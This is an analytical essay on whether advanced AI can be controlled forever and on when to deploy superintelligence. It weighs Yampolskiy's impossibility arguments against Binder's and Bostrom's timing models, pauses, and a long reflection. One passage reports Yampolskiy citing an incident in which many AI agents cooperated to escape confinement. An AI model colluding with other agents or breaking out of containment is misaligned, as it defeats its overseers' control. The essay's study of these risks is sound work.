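The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI can't be kept safe for ever. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to perpetual motion. He says its makers would have to build a "perpetual safety machine", the most complex software ever written, with no bugs on the first try and none for a hundred years or more. The general argument is that a system which keeps learning and rewriting itself always has some chance of a catastrophic failure, so one must eventually happen, and one is enough. This has the same form as the three-premise argument for certain doom, so it is incomplete without a reason why the chance of failure doesn't shrink fast enough to avoid that outcome.

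No known law keeps the failure rate of software above a fixed level. Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine, but conservation of energy rules out those machines whatever their design. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break his reasoning into separate premises, without judging whether they are true. The analysis classes the comparison as a definition and finds an unstated premise, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. That is probably true, but permanent safety requires that no bug ever causes a disaster people can't recover from, not that software has no bugs.

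Koçak and colleagues find that Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun disagree about, among other things, whether people could recover. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as new dangers appear, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulation as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy replies that you can replace a stolen password but not an extinct species. He is right about extinction, but he would also need to show that some failures will cause it before anyone can stop them.

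*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) draws on several more formal results. Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop, and Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to whether a program will harm people. Their proof doesn't rule out showing that a particular program is safe, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully verify a simple one that plays noughts and crosses.

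Another proof shows that no person can predict every decision of a superintelligence, because anyone who could would be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But safety doesn't require predicting every decision. Someone who can't predict a chess program's moves can still predict that it will win, and that it will never move a bishop along a row.

A third argument is that even a perfectly safe AI wouldn't be enough, because someone could remove its safeguards or build an unsafe one and distribute it widely. This is a serious problem in a world of many competing developers. But the argument assumes that nobody can prevent the distribution, and the dominant institution in *AGI and Lock-in* would exist to prevent it.

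Yampolskiy's most general claim is his "Fundamental Thesis of Security", that every security system eventually fails. If yours has not failed yet, he says, "just wait longer". No record of success could refute this, since the failure might always come later. His examples of AI failures show that the hazard is above zero today, and perhaps high. On another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), he cites an incident at OpenAI in which many AI agents worked together to break out of confinement. The incident is good evidence against trusting present safeguards, but little evidence of how the hazard will change over the long run.

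His 2020 paper quotes a better test from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. To prove that safe self-improvement is impossible, someone would have to show that an AI can't keep its total chance of failure low over many rounds of modification. The total can't stay low if the risk per round is constant, but it can if the risk halves with each new version. Yampolskiy expects the risk to grow instead, because people's ability to check AI systems will fall further behind as the systems become more intelligent. He may be right, but his forecast depends on how fast capability and control each improve, and because he estimates neither rate, he is assuming a persistent hazard rather than demonstrating one.

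Yampolskiy's opponents haven't shown that the hazard will fall fast enough either. A claim of permanent safety needs as much evidence as a claim of certain failure, and he is right that nobody has proved the control problem solvable.

A forecast with a date needs different evidence from one without. Fridman reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of AGI eventually destroying civilisation at 99.99% or more. The risk would have to average about 9% a year for the chance to reach that level within a century, but any constant risk, however small, would be enough for it to get there eventually.

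Yampolskiy and *AGI and Lock-in* also partly address different kinds of AI. Yampolskiy analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. The institution described in *AGI and Lock-in* could stop at AI of about human ability and forbid anything stronger. Both could be right if AI can be stable only when it stops improving.

Yampolskiy's solution is a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he thinks should be easy because "you don't have to do anything". Individuals can refrain from building it, but a permanent ban would need every government and company to refrain for ever, or someone to stop those that didn't. By his own thesis, any system that enforces the ban will eventually fail. The ban could still postpone the danger for a very long time, which may be reason enough to want it.

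### The same tools for good and bad ends

The methods that could stop anyone from ever using a doomsday weapon could also keep a tyranny in power. An institution that stores its values exactly, relies on loyal AI and has no rivals is just as hard to remove if its values are cruel. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. We can't tell from this argument, or from the theorem about absorbing states, which state that will be, and the first one available might be the easiest to impose.

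Yampolskiy's thesis, if true, would offer some hope, since the security system protecting a tyranny would also have to fail one day. But a regime that lasted a million years would seem permanent to almost everyone who lived under it.

One way to reduce the danger is to make an institution resist all change except through a few approved means, such as voting or moral argument. MacAskill's point about designed preferences shows how this could fail. Rulers who choose what the next generation wants could keep holding elections and never lose one. They wouldn't need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. Protecting the right to choose a different future would therefore require protecting voters from having their preferences designed, as well as protecting the vote.

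MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people may have to fix some institutions in place to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger of doing this, because a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to give everyone centuries to reflect, could also impose its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under open competition. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill also warned against locking in today's best guesses, because they may contain errors that nobody can see yet.

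A narrower institution might enforce only a ban on weapons that could kill everyone and leave all other questions open. This would make a moral mistake less harmful, since the institution would have few values to get wrong. But to enforce even that one rule against everybody, it would need enough power to enforce many others, and people would have to trust its stored judge to refuse to enforce them for as long as the institution lasted.

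## Planning for advanced AI when time is unlimited

A ban that only postpones a danger is worth having if people use the extra time to make the danger smaller, but other dangers continue while they wait. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes two kinds of risk. A *state risk* comes from being in a particular condition, and it builds up with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk* comes from moving into a new condition and, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. State risks are a reason to leave a dangerous condition quickly, whereas a step risk is a reason to wait only if waiting makes the step safer.

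Many writers treat the creation of superintelligence as a step risk, which humanity would run only once, and think the superintelligence might then protect humanity from other dangers. If Yampolskiy is right that people would have to control a superintelligence for ever, creating one would expose them to a new state risk.

### How long to prepare

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, works out when to take such a step. Suppose that deploying a superintelligence today would carry a 10% risk of extinction, and that every ten years of preparation halves this risk. All other extinction risks together run at 0.2% a year until the deployment and at zero afterwards. If people wait *t* years, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the step is

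e^(−0.002*t*) × (1 − 0.1 × 2^(−*t*/10)).

At the start, a year of preparation cuts the AI risk by about 0.7 percentage points, while the other dangers add about 0.2 points of risk. Later years of preparation remove less, because less AI risk is left. After about 18 years, another year would add as much risk as it removes. The AI risk is then 2.8%, and the overall chance of survival is about 94%, compared with 90% for going ahead at once.

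The exact date matters little. Any delay between 10 and 30 years gives about a 93% chance of survival or better, but a delay of more than about 50 years is worse than none. The speed of preparation matters more:

| How preparation lowers the AI risk | Best delay | AI risk at that point | Overall survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves every 2 years | 8 years | 0.6% | 97.8% |
| Halves every 5 years | 14 years | 1.4% | 95.8% |
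| Halves every 10 years | 18 years | 2.8% | 93.7% |
| Halves every 20 years | 17 years | 5.5% | 91.3% |
| Halves every 30 years | 10 years | 8.0% | 90.2% |
| Halves every 40 years | none | 10% | 90% |
| Falls from 10% towards 5%, with the gap halving every 10 years | 9 years | 7.7% | 90.7% |

If preparation is fast, people soon finish most of the work, and if it is very slow, they gain too little by waiting. The best delay also depends on the other risks. If these were 1% a year, it would be best to go ahead at once, and at 0.02% the best delay would be 51 years. If superintelligence only halved the other risks instead of ending them, a civilisation that wanted the longest expected lifetime would wait 28 years.

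Binder also concludes that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, people should eventually deploy the system however dangerous it is, because waiting for ever would mean certain extinction. This case for gambling relies on the three-premise argument, including its premise that hazards don't fall fast enough. If the 0.2% risk halved every century without superintelligence, humanity would have about a 75% chance of lasting for ever, so deploying a system with a fixed 30% risk would never be worthwhile.

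### Whose survival counts

People alive now will also die of ordinary causes while humanity waits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only their interests, leaving out everyone not yet born. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of dying at its age-20 level, which he takes to mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between building it now and never building it, building it raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

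Bostrom's timing model has the same form as Binder's, but each year of waiting carries an ordinary death rate of 2.5% instead of a 0.2% risk of extinction. The table compares the two models when the AI risk halves every ten years.

| AI risk today | Best delay for humanity's survival | Best delay for the average lifespan of people now alive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 18 years | none |
| 25% | 32 years | none |
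| 50% | 42 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 50 years | 18 years |

About 170,000 people die every day, or 1.1 billion over 18 years. Waiting that long cuts the risk of extinction from AI by about 7 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving roughly 600 million people in a population of eight billion. Someone who counts only people alive today, and expects superintelligence to prevent nearly all of those deaths, would therefore go ahead now. They would wait if they also counted the people who could live later, because extinction would then be a far greater loss.

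People alive today would also disagree with each other. By Bostrom's formula, people with ten years left should accept an AI risk of up to 59% now, while those with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 19%.

In his more detailed models, safety research goes fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the real system. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years, with the length depending on test results. In one model, a system's chance of failing a test equals its current risk of causing a catastrophe, and researchers repeat the test whenever they have cut that risk by a fifth. Suppose they test a system at once and after each of the next two improvements. Its chance of passing all three tests is about 4% if its initial risk is 80%, 59% if it is 20%, and 78% if it is 10%. Such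 tests can reveal a very dangerous system, but they can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström uses the term accelerationism for the position that Bostrom mostly supports, and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader expected people to quote the calculation as general support for acceleration, although it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think only existing people count, but that their interests may be part of a more plausible view. He left for later work the question of which timing would minimise existential risk. The difference between the two columns of delays shows how much depends on that question.

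### Whether faster growth is safer

Supporters of faster progress can also argue that it improves humanity's chances of long-term survival. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop the earlier model in which richer societies spend more on safety. They first point out that faster progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose a dangerous stretch takes a century to cross and carries a 0.2% risk of extinction every year. Humanity then has an 82% chance of surviving it. If progress is twice as fast, the stretch takes 50 years and the chance rises to 90%.

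This works for state risks. With step risks, where the danger comes from developing new technologies, the yearly risk may rise with the pace. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk, the chance of getting through stays at 82%, but if it quadruples the yearly risk, the chance falls to 67%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speed could raise or lower step risks.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more confident that permanent stagnation is dangerous when some risky technology already exists, because the hazard then stays above zero for ever. In the newest version of their paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But the benefit of a small acceleration can be modest. In one of their examples, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to just under 66%.

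Their case for speed also assumes that protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. In their example, the hazard equals the level of dangerous technology divided by (1 + *t*)², because safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. If the technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of lasting for ever is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance is zero. AI progress that outran safety research could have the same effect.

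A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* doubts that wealth will make countries cautious, because fear of conquest can drive them to build dangerous weapons even when they are rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their result. They also say the result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from the stricter regulation that richer societies choose.

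In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, Ćirković worries that stars are constantly radiating energy that a civilisation could have used to run minds and that humanity will never be able to recover. He assumes that humanity will eventually settle the whole local supercluster, put 10% of the available energy into computing, and need 10²³ bits for each life. On those assumptions, every century of delay loses about 5 × 10⁴⁶ potential lives.

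That is still a tiny share of what is available. By Ćirković's figures for the supercluster's light and mass, its stars radiate about one part in 100 trillion of its total energy in a century. If a civilisation could use even a thousandth of that total, a century's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion would increase the expected number of lives. Ćirković also mentions a better reason to hurry. A civilisation confined to a small region is more exposed to existential risks while it waits.

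### Pacing AI development

In 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, both called for pacing AI development. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Slower AI progress would give such institutions more time to react.

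Whether pacing makes AI safer depends on what else it slows. If AI arrives ten years later and safety research continues at full speed, the risk in the first example falls from 10% to 5%, but the delay adds a 2% risk from other dangers. If safety researchers need the newest systems to make progress, the delay may add the same 2% risk without making AI any safer. Bostrom prefers a late pause for this reason. If the risk halves every ten years now, a one-year pause cuts it only from 10% to 9.3%. If it halved every six months once researchers had the real system, a one-year pause would cut it from 10% to 2.5%.

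A country that fears a rival may refuse to wait. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that standard investment theory predicts delay when a decision is this uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up AI development. Tan models their behaviour as a game in which each side tries to move first.

Binder's formula shows roughly how strong this pressure could be. Suppose a country thinks there is a 5% chance each year that its rival will deploy superintelligence first, and regards that as no better than extinction. Its yearly loss from waiting rises from 0.2% to 5.2%. If the AI risk halves every ten years, the country would deploy as soon as the risk fell to 43%, instead of waiting until it fell to 2.8%. An agreement both sides could verify would remove much of this pressure. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues for such a deal between the United States and China,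 along with a moratorium on superintelligence. He also wants people to prepare both for AGI next year and for AGI after 2040.

Binder points out that even sharing safety research can backfire. Suppose a careful project has cut the risk of deploying its AI to 4% and will reach 2.8% in five years, when it plans to deploy. A rival's risk is 20%. Because the rival sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, it would deploy once its risk fell to about 13%, which will take nearly seven years. The careful project would therefore deploy first. But if it published a technique that halved the rival's risk to 10%, the rival would already be below its threshold and would deploy at once. Sharing would still make sense if the rival was about to deploy anyway.

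Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could go wrong. It might come too early and make people less willing to pause again, or move the work to secret military programmes. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast once the pause ends.

He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause for extra safety work while it is ahead, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, and an international ban could cover more developers, but both would be harder to end. A ban might also need a powerful enforcement system that could become oppressive.

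A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the date for deployment arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer. They could guard against this by agreeing in advance to deploy once the risk fell below a stated level, but they would need a reliable way to measure the risk.

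### What to settle and what to leave open

After a successful transition to superintelligence, people would still have to decide what to do with it. Ord and MacAskill have both argued for a *long reflection*, a period, perhaps lasting centuries, in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what kind of future would be best. The case for it is strongest if AI can make institutions permanent, because a mistake about values could then last as long as the civilisation.

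Suppose people must choose between two permanent constitutions. The right one is worth 100 and the wrong one 20, and they have a 60% chance of picking the right one today, so choosing now has an expected value of 68. A century of reflection would raise their chance to 90% and the expected value to 92. But if extinction risk is 0.2% a year, they have only an 82% chance of surviving the century, so waiting is worth about 75. At 0.5% a year, waiting is worth about 56, less than choosing now, and at 0.01% it is worth about 91. This is a good reason to reach existential security before starting a long reflection, as Ord proposes.

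Critics object that leaving choices open is also risky. During a long reflection, someone could still build a weapon that kills everyone, or seize resources in space and refuse to give them up. People might therefore have to make a few protections permanent, such as the narrow weapons ban described earlier.

Even those protections need not be completely irreversible. Suppose people vote every ten years on whether to lift a ban, and each time there is a 1% chance that they lift it by mistake. The ban will last about 1,000 years on average. If lifting it takes two successive votes, the average rises to about 100,000 years, and people with a good reason to lift it have to wait only ten years longer. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, but a false belief that lasts for decades could sway both votes.

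If the chance of a mistake stays constant, either ban will still end eventually. Slow reversibility is therefore safest for dangers that people expect to remove before then, such as a weapon they can develop a defence against. It is less suitable for a weapon that will always be able to kill everyone.

### Planning without a last date

Some critics argue that nobody can plan properly for an unlimited future. They rely on a theorem that Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon published in 2003. It covers planning problems with unlimited time, where the planner can see only part of the world and actions have uncertain effects. No algorithm can tell, for every such problem, whether some plan would reach the goal with more than a given probability.

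Deciding which of two choices is better is just as hard. Suppose one choice leads into one of these problems and the other gives a guaranteed payoff. Anyone who could always pick the better choice could also tell whether the first was worth more than that payoff, which no algorithm can do in general. On this view, people who claim that one policy is best for the far future are relying on rules of thumb and shouldn't present their conclusion as a proof.

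One reply is that people need to plan only until civilisation becomes stable. With a fixed last date, the number of possible plans is finite, so a computer could in principle compare them all. That may not help much in practice, because the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 128 plans for three steps and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten.

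The critics answer that the date of stability may not be fixed. Astronomers can calculate when a known asteroid will pass the Earth, but the date when AI becomes safe depends on what people do. Astronomers can also see whether the asteroid has missed, while no general method can check whether an arbitrary program is safe. Planners might therefore mistake a hidden danger for stability, or choose a police state because its stability is easier to see.

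This is a real difficulty, but the theorem rules out only a single method that solves every problem, and some problems with unlimited time are easy. Binder's problem has no last date, yet simple algebra solves it because nothing changes after the step. The far future also matters less when some risk never goes away. If the risk of extinction is at least 1% a century whatever people do, humanity will almost certainly not last 1,000 centuries, so a plan that ignores everything after that loses very little. Planning is hardest for a civilisation that might last for ever.

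A civilisation with unlimited time can divide the task of limiting extinction risk between generations. To keep the total risk over all future time below 1%, it could allow 0.5% in the first century, 0.25% in the second, and half as much in each century after that. The tenth century's limit would then be about 0.001%, which might be too strict. If each century's limit were instead 0.6% divided by the square of the century's number, the total would still be just under 1%, and the tenth century could run a risk of 0.006%. Each generation would have to stay within its own limit and avoid leaving dangers that later generations couldn't reduce. It would also need to measure risks that may be far too small to detect.
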